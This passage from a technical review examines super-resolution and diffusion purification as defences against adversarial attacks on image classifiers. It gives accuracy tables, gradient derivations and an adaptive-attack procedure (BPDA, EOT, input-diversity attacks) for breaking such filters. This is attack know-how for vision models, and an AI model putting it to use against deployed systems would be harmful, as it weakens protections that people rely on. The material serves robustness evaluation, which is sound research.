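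Super-resolution isn't designed to remove either kind. Dai and colleagues point out that earlier super-resolution methods reuse the pixels and features of the small image and can carry a perturbation into the enlarged one. Mustafa and colleagues note that EDSR may not handle such noise, so they put a denoiser before it. Upscaling alone also roughly preserves the protective noise that artists add to their pictures, according to *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). If much of the perturbation remains after enlargement, part of the benefit must come from how the classifier responds to it.

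### The change of scale

Mustafa and colleagues repeated their test with interpolation instead of a trained network. The table shows the accuracy of Inception-v3, in per cent, on NIPS-DEV, the 1,000 images from the 2017 contest. All resizing is by a factor of 2, without the wavelet step. The FGSM budget is 10 levels. The last two columns are for attacks computed with random resizing, first without momentum and then with it.

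| Processing | Clean | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | DI²-FGSM | MDI²-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9 | 23.1 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Nearest neighbour, enlarge | 94.9 | 52.9 | 82.5 | 36.0 | 16.1 |
| Bilinear, enlarge | 94.3 | 50.1 | 80.1 | 34.8 | 10.2 |
| Bicubic, enlarge | 93.9 | 49.2 | 79.3 | 31.2 | 9.6 |
| EDSR, enlarge | 90.4 | 69.8 | 90.5 | 48.9 | 26.1 |
| Nearest neighbour, enlarge then shrink | 93.5 | 16.8 | 44.4 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
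| Nearest neighbour, shrink then enlarge | 84.1 | 16.0 | 41.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

Against Carlini–Wagner, nearest-neighbour enlargement, which copies each pixel into a 2 × 2 block, gives 82.5%, compared with 90.5% for EDSR and 0.3% with no defence. It achieves about nine tenths of EDSR's gain without any learned detail. Under FGSM it achieves about two thirds, so the trained network contributes more there. Nearest-neighbour enlargement also beats bilinear and bicubic interpolation in every column, although it is the only one of the three that does no smoothing. This suggests that the benefit does not come mainly from removing fine patterns.

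EDSR improves accuracy on attacked images more than nearest-neighbour enlargement does, but its accuracy on clean images is 4.5 points lower. If every error counts the same, EDSR is the better choice only when more than about 36% of incoming images carry a Carlini–Wagner attack, or about 21% carry an FGSM attack of this size.

A small calculation shows how copying pixels can weaken a perturbation. Suppose that an attack adds +8, −8, +8, −8 along a row, and that the classifier has a filter with the weights (1, −2, 1), which responds to rapid changes. Centred on a −8, the filter gives 8 + 16 + 8 = 32. Centred on a +8, it gives −32. After nearest-neighbour enlargement the pattern is

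+8, +8, −8, −8, +8, +8, −8, −8

and every position now has one neighbour with the same value. Centred on the second pixel, the filter gives 8 − 16 − 8 = −16, so the response has shrunk from 32 to 16. No pixel value has become smaller, but the stripes are now too wide for this filter. Shrinking the row back to its old size restores the original pattern and the response of 32.

Enlargement can weaken the filter's response to the object in the picture less than its response to the perturbation. At an edge between pixel values of 60 and 140, the same filter gives 60 − 120 + 140 = 80, and it still gives 80 after enlargement because the edge is just as abrupt. The response to the edge was 2.5 times as strong as the response to the perturbation and is now 5 times as strong. Coarser perturbations also lose less. A pattern with stripes two pixels wide starts with a response of 16 everywhere and still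 reaches 16 after doubling, though only at every second pixel. A real classifier has thousands of filters in many layers, but the example shows why scale and frequency are hard to separate. Doubling the width of an image halves every frequency in it, measured in cycles per pixel.

In the two rows of the table where the image returns to its original size, most of the benefit disappears, which supports this explanation. But in one of them, accuracy on Carlini–Wagner images rises from 0.3% to 44.4% when it should not have changed. Exact nearest-neighbour enlargement by 2 turns each pixel into four copies, and exact nearest-neighbour shrinking keeps one of the four, so the result should be identical to the input. The paper does not explain the rise.

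The software may have rounded or compressed the images between the two steps, or chosen pixels that didn't line up with the copied blocks. Rounding or mild compression would fit the FGSM column, because the FGSM images gained nothing from the round trip, and FGSM with a budget of 10 changes pixels by whole levels. Whatever the cause, it may also have contributed to the 82.5% for enlargement alone, so a cautious estimate of the effect of scale is 38 points, the difference between enlarged images and those shrunk back.

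Some attacks also depend closely on the exact pixel grid. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), which introduced the random resizing and padding defence, reports that changing an image's size by a single pixel can weaken an attack. In an experiment with only four ways of padding the image by one pixel, iterated attacks computed for one padding carried over poorly to the others, while single-step attacks carried over well. This matches the table above, where enlargement undoes far more of the iterated Carlini–Wagner attacks than of the single-step FGSM attacks.

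Carlini–Wagner attacks are also fragile because they can stop searching for a small perturbation as soon as the wrong class overtakes the correct one. This happens when κ, the confidence setting in their loss, is 0. If the wrong class then scores 5.1 and the correct class 5.0, any processing that shifts the difference by more than 0.1 toward the correct class restores the label. An attacker who sets κ to 5 aims for a lead of 5 and accepts a larger perturbation. Good results against the attack with κ = 0 are therefore weak evidence of how well the same processing would work against an attacker who wants a margin of safety.

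The classifier must also recognize the enlarged object. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) explains that the usual random cropping during training makes objects look larger than they do in testing. In the paper's example, enlarging test images by a factor of about 1.25 corrects this mismatch, but the larger input also changes the statistics of the network's activations. This may help explain why classifiers still work well when images are enlarged by a factor of 2 but misclassify many of them at 3 or 4.

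### Attacks that survive enlargement

If a perturbation fails because it fits only one image size, an attacker can compute it for many sizes. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, did this to fool classifiers whose weights the attacker doesn't know. They had noticed that iterated attacks overfit, meaning that the perturbation becomes so specific to one network that it rarely works on another. Their diverse-input attack, DI²-FGSM, changes a single term of the iterated attack:

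xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(∇J(T(xₜ), y)) }

T enlarges the image in half of the steps, on average, from 299 pixels to a random width below 330, and pads it with zeros to 330 pixels, at a random position. It leaves the image unchanged in the other steps. The enlarging steps add little to a pattern that works at only one size or position, because the next gradient is likely to push it in another direction, while a pattern that works at many sizes keeps growing.

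Xie and colleagues computed perturbations on Inception-v3, with a budget of 15 levels, and tested them on the related network Inception-v4. Perturbations from the plain iterated method fooled Inception-v4 14.8% of the time. Adding random resizing to the method raised this to 35.5%, adding momentum instead raised it to 36.6%, and adding both raised it to 63.9%.

These attacks are also much more effective against super-resolution. In the main experiment by Mustafa and colleagues, with EDSR alone in front of Inception-v3, accuracy was 95.9% under the plain iterated attack and 95.2% under the version with only momentum added. It fell to 57.2% under DI²-FGSM and 27.1% under MDI²-FGSM. Momentum made almost no difference on its own, but it lowered accuracy by 30 points when combined with random resizing. The attacks resized images by no more than about 10%, yet the perturbations often still worked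 after enlargement by a factor of 2. The attackers didn't need to know the defender's scale factor, or even that the images would be enlarged.

These attacks also work against JPEG compression, which doesn't change the image's size. Accuracy with JPEG compression was 77.5% under the plain iterated attack but only 2.1% under DI²-FGSM. With the random resizing defence, whose operations the attack imitates, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 7.0%. Varying the image's size during the attack seems to make the perturbation more robust in general. Super-resolution resisted the attack better than either of these defences, probably because it enlarges the image by a factor of 2, far outside the range of sizes used in the attack.

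Most attacks meant to carry over to unknown models now use random resizing by default, according to *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026), but Jiang and Chen found that it doesn't always help. On ImageNet, random resizing raised the success rate of perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 from 44.0% to 58.6% against four other classifiers. For perturbations computed on a network trained to resist attacks, it lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7%. They tentatively suggest that resizing always distorts the gradient somewhat but also averages out noise, and a robust network's gradients contain little noise. Tests of a filter should therefore include attacks with and without random resizing, computed on both kinds of network. Jiang and Chen did not test super-resolution, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

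An attacker can also compute a perturbation through some other purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, computed perturbations through one diffusion-based purifier and tested the images on others based on filtering, compression or diffusion. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average with a budget of only 4/255. Super-resolution on its own was not tested, but some of the purifiers that failed work quite differently from the one used to compute the attack.

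Combining several scales does not solve the problem either. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) examined a classifier that shrinks each image to several resolutions, adds noise, enlarges the copies again and combines the results. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, it kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only about 11% under attacks designed to defeat it.

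### Small networks on edge devices

Cameras, door locks and other edge devices often run compact classifiers such as MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. To save computation, these networks use depthwise-separable convolutions, which filter each channel separately and then mix the channels. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common preprocessing filters protect these networks as well as they protect ResNet-50, which uses ordinary convolutions.

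They took 500 images from Tiny ImageNet that all three networks classified correctly, attacked them with FGSM and applied six kinds of filter. None of the filters was a super-resolution network. The closest, a resizing filter, shrinks the image to a half or three quarters of its width and enlarges it again, so the classifier sees objects at their original size. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that each filter undid at the smallest perturbation budget, which was 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, nominally about an eighth of a pixel level.

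| Filter | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits (16 values) | 52.2 | 16.3 | 0.2 |
| Blur, then JPEG | 31.2 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| Strong blur | 29.1 | 17.6 | 0.4 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.1 | 18.3 | 0.6 |
| Median of 5 × 5 pixels | 22.1 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| Shrink to half, then enlarge | 15.7 | 5.5 | 0.4 |

On MobileNetV2, every filter undid less than 9% of attacks at the larger budgets. Mukta and colleagues attribute the gap to the network's depthwise-separable convolutions, which they think make perturbations line up more closely with the direction that changes the label. They did not test this directly, and their three networks differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause. MobileNetV2 also recovered least in Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests of small super-resolution networks.

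The EfficientNetB0 column looks more like an experimental error than a property of the network. A slight blur left 91.8% of clean images correctly classified but undid only 0.2% of attacks, even though their nominal budget was far below one pixel level. The reported PSNR between clean and attacked images stayed at 4.56 dB at every budget, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 151 levels per pixel. Mukta and colleagues attribute this PSNR to scaling inside the network and exclude it from their image-quality comparison. But if the attacked images reached the classifier in the wrong range of values, it would have failed on nearly all of them with or without a filter.

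Another result raises the same suspicion, because a perturbation rarely works better on a network it wasn't designed for. Even at the smallest budget, perturbations computed on MobileNetV2 fooled ResNet-50 every time, and those computed on ResNet-50 always fooled MobileNetV2. Attacks computed directly on the two networks succeeded only 91% and 94% of the time at that budget.

Mukta and colleagues propose using the failed filters to detect attacks. The device would classify each image twice, before and after filtering, and add up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. The device would reject the image if the sum exceeded a threshold chosen on clean images. The filtering takes less than a millisecond, but the second classification takes as long as the first, around 400 milliseconds for the two small networks in their tests.

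Their measurements do not support this rule. On EfficientNetB0, the filters lowered accuracy on clean images by 23 percentage points on average, while almost no attacked image returned to its correct label. They take this to suggest that filtering changes the network's output for clean images but hardly changes it for attacked ones. If so, a rule that rejects images whose output changes a lot would mostly reject clean ones. Rounding to 4 bits, for example, changed the label of at least 43% of clean images. The recovery rates also do not show that the output for attacked images stayed the same, because an image that moves from one wrong label to another still counts as not recovered. The study does not report the differences in probability that the rule depends on, or the rule's detection and false alarm rates.

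Nie and colleagues observed the opposite pattern in CLIP. When they removed middle and high frequencies, the features of clean images changed gradually, while those of attacked images changed abruptly, even at a perturbation budget of 1/255. A threshold on the change makes sense in that case, and they use one to decide which images to repair. Anyone who wants to detect attacks by filtering should first measure whether clean or attacked images change more on their own classifier, then repeat the test with attacks designed to keep that difference small as well as fool the classifier.

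## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

Attacks computed on the classifier alone test a filter against an attacker who hasn't taken it into account. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call such tests "of very limited utility" and advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers meet these conditions, but the choice of upscaler hardly does, because there are few good ones to guess from and replacing one means training or installing another.

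### The procedure

1. State the attacker's goal, budget and knowledge. For a filter with public weights, the attacker knows every weight and setting.
2. Join the denoiser, the upscaler and the classifier in one program, so that a gradient can run from the classifier's loss back to the pixels the attacker controls.
3. Check that each step passes on a usable gradient, and give any step that doesn't a stand-in.
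4. Run PGD on the whole system from a random start within the budget, always classifying through the real filter.
5. Attack the same images through the classifier alone, and with a method that only needs queries, such as Square Attack. Count an image as correct only if it survives every attack.
6. If the filter still looks strong, find out why the attacks failed, change the loss or the gradient, and try again.

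The last step, adapting the attack to the defence, usually takes the most work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes it as a loop: guess why the defence might fail, write a loss that gradient descent can minimise, run the attack, and use what went wrong to improve the guess. The robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on the defence's true robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower it.

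### The gradient through the filter

Let W be the wavelet denoiser, G the super-resolution network and C the classifier. The system computes u = W(x), then v = G(u), then C(v). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the attacker's image is

∇ₓJ = A_Wᵀ · A_Gᵀ · ∇ᵥJ(C(v), y)

A_W and A_G are the Jacobians of the two steps, tables that list how much each output value changes with each input value. The product is read from right to left, starting with the classifier's gradient for the enlarged 598 × 598-pixel image. The upscaler step converts this into a gradient for the 299 × 299-pixel image, and the denoiser step converts that into one for the original pixels. The full table for G would have 1,072,812 rows and 268,203 columns, but ordinary backpropagation computes the product without building the table.

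An attacker who knows the defence can compute gradients through EDSR. Its convolutions, additions and pixel shuffle are linear. Its activation function, max(0, ·), has slope 0 below zero and slope 1 above it, so it is differentiable everywhere except at zero, and classifiers use the same function. Lim and colleagues also needed gradients to pass through these layers to train EDSR.

Mustafa and colleagues nevertheless describe their filter as a non-differentiable pipeline that is difficult to bypass, and they attribute this property to the wavelet step. The colour conversion and the wavelet transform are linear too, so only soft thresholding could cause trouble. Its slope is

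dc′/dc = 0 if |c| < T, and 1 if |c| > T

and it lacks a slope only where |c| equals T exactly, which almost never happens. The threshold T also depends on the coefficients, but it does so smoothly in nearly all cases, and an attacker can simply treat it as fixed during each step.

The flat part of this function does hinder the attacker, though. In the earlier example of a smooth picture, T was 20 levels, so a coefficient of 11.3 became 0, and the slope there is also 0. The attacker can't tell from the gradient that a coefficient of 25 would get through. In the textured picture, T was 2.5, so a coefficient of 11.3 passes with slope 1. An attacker who knows the defence can therefore put the changes where there is texture, or use one of the methods below to get a signal from the flat part.

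### BPDA, EOT and gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced BPDA for steps without a usable gradient. The attack runs the real filter F forwards, but on the way back it replaces F with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Since a filter is supposed to leave the picture nearly unchanged, the simplest stand-in is the identity, which returns its input:

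∇ₓJ(C(F(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵥJ(C(v), y), taken at v = F(x)

The attacker filters the image, computes the classifier's gradient for the filtered version, and applies it to the unfiltered one, as if the filter left the image unchanged. This approximation makes each step slightly inaccurate, so the attack usually needs more steps than it would with the exact gradient. Using the approximation in the forward pass as well works far worse, because the attack is then no longer optimised against the real filter.

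The identity is a good stand-in for the wavelet step. An upscaler changes the image's size, so interpolation is its natural stand-in. With nearest-neighbour enlargement by 2, the gradient for each original pixel is the sum of the gradients for its four copies. EDSR doesn't need a stand-in, but rounding to whole pixel values does, and so does JPEG compression if the defender saves the denoised image as a JPG. A pixel value of 100.3 still rounds to 100 after a tiny change, so the slope of the rounding function is 0 nearly everywhere.

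EOT deals with a different obstacle, a filter that makes random choices t. The attacker averages the gradient over K draws:

∇ₓJ ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓJ(C(tₖ(x)), y)

If the filter is deterministic, all K gradients are identical, so averaging them gives the attacker the same step for K times the computation. Wang and colleagues therefore set K to 1 for deterministic systems. The wavelet step and EDSR are both deterministic, so EOT cannot strengthen an attack on them.

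A defence causes gradient masking if it deprives attackers of useful gradients without removing the images that fool it. Athalye and colleagues found this in seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, and they broke six of the seven completely. Two of the broken ones were random resizing and the quilting and total-variance defence of Guo and colleagues, which both fell to 0% on ImageNet. Mustafa and colleagues used these same two as rivals in their comparison a year later. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

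- A single-step attack does better than an iterated one.
- An attack without access to the defence's gradients does better than one with it.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't succeed every time.
- Random sampling within the budget finds images that fool the system when gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't lead to more successful attacks.

Any of these means that the attack needs repair, but their absence proves much less. Athalye and colleagues say that their list may not cover every case, and Popovic (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warns against using it as a test to pass.

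### The 2019 filter

Mustafa and colleagues tested their filter against an attacker with complete knowledge of the denoiser and the upscaler. The table gives percentage accuracy on NIPS-DEV, where the filtered system scores 90.9% without an attack. MI-FGSM is the iterated attack with momentum.

| Attack | Budget | No filter | Filter, attacker unaware | Filter, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
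| FGSM | 2/255 | 22.1 | 87.5 | 60.7 |
| FGSM | 5/255 | 20.0 | 79.9 | 49.5 |
| FGSM | 10/255 | 23.1 | 70.1 | 36.0 |
| I-FGSM | 16/255 | 10.1 | 90.1 | 30.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 16/255 | 1.4 | 89.8 | 30.6 |

Under the iterated attack, accuracy is 90.1% if the attacker ignores the filter and 30.7% if the attacker includes it. The paper's conclusion that the filter works equally well in both settings contradicts these figures.

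The same paper reports that BPDA and EOT don't substantially break the filter. With EOT, a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 lowered accuracy by only 8.9 points. But FGSM with a budget of 5/255 had lowered it by 41 points from the clean score, to 49.5%, and every image FGSM produced is also within the 8/255 budget. A working attack at 8/255 must therefore do at least that much damage. The small drop shows a fault in the attack and is almost no evidence of how robust the filter is. EOT averages over random steps, but the filter has none and the paper doesn't name any.

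Their two checks for masking are also unconvincing. They point out that iterated attacks beat single-step ones, but the figures they cite come from classifiers without the filter, where the filter could not have masked anything. They also note, correctly, that attackers who know about the defence do better than those who don't. This shows that the gradient through the filter carries useful information, which is hard to reconcile with calling the pipeline non-differentiable. It doesn't show that the attack was anywhere near as strong as it could be.

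The attack was probably not as strong as it could have been. The iterated attack reduced the unprotected classifier's accuracy only to 10.1%, while the version with momentum reduced it to 1.4% with the same budget. The paper gives the budget of the defence-aware attacks but not the number of steps. The 30.7% is best read as an upper limit on the defence's accuracy, and a longer attack would probably lower it much further.

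Mustafa and colleagues also tried super-resolution as a training aid. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on clean images, images attacked with FGSM, and enlarged versions of the attacked images, then attacked it with full knowledge of its weights. The enlarged images helped a little. Under ten steps of PGD with a budget of 0.02 (about 5 of 255 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1), accuracy was 6.0% for the ordinary classifier, 7.8% after the usual adversarial training, and 10.2% with the enlarged images added.

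### Attacking through the upscaler

Researchers had attacked classifiers through a super-resolution network before anyone proposed one as a defence. *When deep fool meets deep prior* (2018) treats the upscaler and whatever uses the enlarged picture as one system and optimises a perturbation of the small image through both. It does this for three tasks: classification, captioning and style transfer, which repaints a picture in the manner of another. The attack stays hidden until someone enlarges the image, and ordinary use of the small version is barely affected. For a classifier, such an attacker wants an x′ that satisfies

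C(x′) = y but C(G(x′)) ≠ y

The image is harmful only when it is upscaled, so adding the upscaler as a defence has given the attacker a new way in. A defender who compares the labels before and after upscaling would notice that they differ, but an attacker who expects this can aim for the same wrong label both times. *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (2026) presents a later, related attack that alters the upscaler's weights instead of the image, which is a good reason to check where downloaded weights come from.

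### What strong tests did to other filters

Tests of other filters suggest how much of the 30.7% might survive a stronger attack. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) ran BPDA against six filters, including JPEG compression, total variation and pixel deflection, the defence from which Mustafa and colleagues took their wavelet step. After 50 rounds, accuracy was below 5% for all but one filter. The wavelet step did not stop the attack, though the attack's ℓ2 limit makes its strength hard to compare with a budget of 8/255 or 16/255.

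*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful of these evaluations. The researchers put image compressors in front of a ResNet-50 and attacked each one in several ways. Hyperprior, HiFiC and CRDR are neural networks that compress an image and rebuild it. HiFiC adds adversarial training for realistic texture to a design like Hyperprior's, and CRDR has a setting for realism. The researchers also trained a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another, to imitate each compressor. They used the U-Net's gradient in the attack because it is a better stand-in for the compressor's than that of the identity function. The table shows accuracy in per cent with a budget of 8/255.

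| Filter | Clean | Attack on classifier alone | Filter's own gradient | BPDA, identity | BPDA, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3 | 60.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 27.2 | 78.7 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 56.8 | 6.7 | 32.2 | 8.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.1 | 8.6 | 33.6 | 12.1 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 57.4 | 23.9 | 50.8 | 26.6 |

Hyperprior is a clear example of masking. When an attack uses Hyperprior's own gradient, accuracy stays at its clean level, so a test with only that gradient would suggest perfect robustness. An attack that ignores Hyperprior does far better, which is the second sign on the list, and an attack that uses the U-Net's gradient breaks it completely. When Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, the attack did about as well as before, which confirmed the masking. An evaluation has not tested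 the defence if the true gradient barely beats a random one.

No single attack is the best against every filter. The U-Net attack is the most effective against JPEG and Hyperprior, while attacks using the filter's own gradients are the most effective against HiFiC and CRDR. The U-Net attack also ran for 100 steps and the others for 10, so the columns differ in step count as well as in the gradients used.

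Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes a compressor harder to attack, and that masking doesn't explain this. The advantage shrinks as the attack gets longer. After 10 steps at 8/255, CRDR with high realism was 15.8 points ahead of the low-realism version. After 400 steps, the high-realism version scored 6.5% and the low-realism version 1.5%, so neither offers much protection at that budget. At 4/255, they scored 19.2% and 7.7%. None of the filters was an upscaler, so it is still unknown whether a generative upscaler would resist longer than EDSR.

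They also tested a defence that compresses the image as a JPEG 50 times. When the attack computed its gradient through all 50 rounds, accuracy was 67.9%, close to the 69.9% on clean images. When it computed the gradient through only one round, accuracy under the full defence fell to 7.1%. The repeated compression had made the gradient less useful to the attacker, but the model was still vulnerable. Filters that repeatedly shrink and enlarge an image, as SuperPure does, need the same test, with an attack that computes its gradient through fewer rounds than the defence uses.

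A filter may survive BPDA only because the function BPDA substitutes for it is a poor approximation. Wang and colleagues examined what purifiers do to clean images in a July 2026 study. Mean and Gaussian filters and JPEG compression return something close to their input, so the identity function is a fair approximation. Diffusion purifiers redraw structure even in a clean image, so using the identity function points the attack in the wrong direction.

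The results of their transfer test, in which they attacked one diffusion purifier and tried the images on other purifiers, fit this account. When they used the identity as a stand-in for the diffusion purifier's gradient, the images fooled the system behind a mean filter 77.6% of the time, but the system behind DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, only 15.8% of the time. With the real gradient, the rates rose to 94.2% and 63.6%. The poor stand-in only partly explains the 15.8%, because DiffPure also removes more of any perturbation than a mean filter does. When they attacked the mean and Gaussian filters directly, using the filters' own gradients, every attack succeeded.

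Räber and colleagues found something similar with a diffusion purifier. Under their U-Net attack at 8/255, accuracy was 69%, compared with 68% on clean images. PGD with EOT cut accuracy to about 20% by using the gradient through a shortened, nine-step version of the purifier, though they could test only 64 images.

Against an attacker who knows the defence, EDSR is probably similar to the simple filters. It is trained to minimise pixel error, so its output stays close to an interpolated copy of the input, and the attacker can also compute its gradient. It is easier to attack than a diffusion purifier.

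Developers can also protect a classifier by training it to resist attacks. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 classifiers trained this way, and accuracy fell in every case. The best of these classifiers reached 51.1% at 8/255 without the filter and 46.0% with it. No filter in the table kept the ordinary ResNet-50 above 23.9% under the attack that lowered accuracy most. Where the classifier can be replaced, switching to one trained to resist attacks is therefore the better first option.

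### A checklist for judging a result

A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the checklist of Carlini and colleagues, who advise against relying on FGSM and ask for clean accuracy, a varied set of attacks, a curve of attack success against perturbation budget, and evidence that the attacks have converged. For a super-resolution filter, readers need five numbers to judge whether a claimed robust accuracy is meaningful.

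1. Attack steps. Start with 100 and keep doubling until accuracy stops falling. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. CRDR with high realism scored 24.4% after 10 steps at 8/255, 8.9% after 100 and 6.5% after 400, so a test that stopped at 10 would have overstated its accuracy almost fourfold.

2. Random restarts. An attack can get stuck, and a new starting point within the budget gives it another chance. If each start has a 5% chance of fooling the system on a difficult image, 20 independent starts succeed 64% of the time. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), going to 100 steps lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but 100 steps with 1,000 restarts brought it to 52.9%. The last figure comes from 1,000 images, so chance may account for some of the difference. With a randomised filter, restarts can also make the defence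 look worse than it is. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) points out that even a clean image will eventually fail if someone submits it often enough, so clean images should get the same number of tries.

3. Budget sweep. Test several budgets with an iterated attack and continue until accuracy collapses. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so a system that still recognises most of them has defeated the attack program and nothing else. FGSM is unsuitable for this. In the 2019 test it left the unprotected classifier at 20.0% with 5 levels and at 23.1% with 10.

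4. Sample size. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n images is about 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 30%, that is 9 points with 100 images, 2.8 with 1,000 and 1.3 with 5,000. A difference of 3 points between two upscalers means little on 100 images, unless both faced the same ones and the comparison goes image by image.

5. Clean baseline. Give the accuracy of the complete system on unattacked images, and that of the bare classifier under an equally strong attack. CRDR's high-realism version kept 11.5 points more than the low-realism one after 400 steps at 4/255, but it had started 15.9 points ahead.

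## Combining super-resolution with diffusion purification

A diffusion purifier adds random noise to an image to mask an attacker's perturbation, then uses a diffusion network to remove the noise. Such purifiers are harder to attack than simple filters, but they remove fine detail. Super-resolution adds detail, so several groups have tried combining the two.

### Adding noise and removing it

Let x′ be the attacked image and n random noise. The purifier first mixes them:

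xₜ = √γₜ · x′ + √(1 − γₜ) · n

A purifier mixes the image with noise, as SR3's training does, but stops adding noise long before the picture disappears. A diffusion network trained on clean photographs then removes the noise in small steps. SR3's network also receives the small image as a guide, whereas the purifier's network has only what is still visible through the noise.

The noise level t′ runs from 1 to 1,000. DiffPure, the 2022 method that most later work builds on, uses 150 for ImageNet. At that level, with the usual noise schedule, the image keeps about 89% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 59 levels out of 255. A perturbation of 4 levels remains, but the network can hardly distinguish it from the noise. The DiffPure paper proves that adding noise never makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more different.

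Purification also removes real detail. The noise hides faint texture, and the network replaces it with something plausible, so a purified image can end up further from the original than the attacked one was. Park and colleagues show this with two clean photographs. After purification, ResNet-50 mistook a bubble for an obelisk and a terrapin for a mud turtle. Its accuracy on clean images was 76.1% without a purifier, 74.5% with t′ = 10 and 67.8% with t′ = 150. The time per image also rose, from about 1 second to 19.

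### PuriFlow and its reasoning

Park and colleagues put a super-resolution step in front of the purifier. Their method, PuriFlow, uses only ready-made networks:

1. Enlarge the image by a factor of 2 with a super-resolution network.
2. Shrink it back to its original size by bilinear interpolation.
3. Add noise up to level t′.
4. Remove the noise with the diffusion network.
5. Classify the result.

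In PuriFlow, the classifier receives objects at their usual size, so the method lacks the change of scale that explained much of the benefit in the 2019 experiments. Any gain from the first two steps must come from how the network changes the pixels.

Park and colleagues expect the combination to help because perturbations affect a classifier's early layers, which respond to edges and texture. They compared features of processed and clean images at several layers of VGG-19. Raising t′ from 10 to 90 did little to restore the early features. A single round trip through the upscaler brought them closer to the clean ones than diffusion did, and the round trip followed by diffusion did better than diffusion alone at every layer shown. They conclude that super-resolution repairs fine features that diffusion cannot recover and gives the diffusion network a better starting point.

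The comparison favours upscalers such as ESRGAN, which was trained to match VGG features. That can't be the whole explanation, because PuriFlow later reached its best accuracy with MDSR, a relative of EDSR trained only on pixel error.

They also offer a mathematical argument. With G for the upscaler and R for the shrinking step, their proposition is that

R(G(x′)) ≈ Π(x′)

where Π projects an image onto the flat surface that touches the manifold of natural images at the clean image x. The part of the perturbation that points away from the manifold would then disappear.

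The proposition requires an ideal, smooth super-resolution network, and the proof in Park and colleagues' supplement depends mostly on what they mean by "ideal". They assume that the round trip returns a clean image unchanged, which is reasonable. They also assume that, near a clean image, the round trip keeps only changes along the manifold, which is nearly the result they want to prove. An upscaler could be ideal in a different sense if it always produced an image that shrinks back exactly to its input. The round trip would then return the attacked image with its perturbation intact.

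The error term also matters more than the proof suggests. It grows with the square of the perturbation's ℓ2 size, which the proof assumes is tiny. For a 224 × 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 size of up to 6.1, which is 37 when squared.

Park and colleagues' experiment with repeated round trips doesn't fit a projection either, because projecting an image a second time changes nothing. When they applied the round trip up to three times without diffusion, the images moved further from the originals. Accuracy on attacked images rose and then levelled off, while accuracy on clean images fell.

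### Results when the attacker doesn't know the purifier

The main ablation used ImageNet and ResNet-50, with ESRGAN as the upscaler and t′ = 10. The attack was 100 steps of PGD on the classifier alone, with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Processing | Clean | Attacked | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 0.0 | – |
| Super-resolution only | 73.7 | 30.7 | 0.01 |
| Diffusion only | 74.5 | 38.4 | 1.08 |
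| Super-resolution, then diffusion | 74.0 | 49.9 | 1.09 |

Adding the upscaler to the purifier raises accuracy on attacked images by 11.5 points, while adding a hundredth of a second and lowering clean accuracy by half a point. Park and colleagues call this synergy, which may be too strong a word. If each step repaired its share of the images independently of the other, and the maximum accuracy was 76.1%, the combination would reach about 54%.

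The upscaler's gain was also measured at a very low noise level, t′ = 10, where the noise is only about 6 levels, hardly more than the perturbation. With the upscaler in place, raising t′ to 30, 50 and 90 increased accuracy under attack to 61.4%, 65.7% and 68.8%, while clean accuracy fell by only a point. More noise therefore helped more than the upscaler had, although t′ = 90 takes about nine times as long as t′ = 10.

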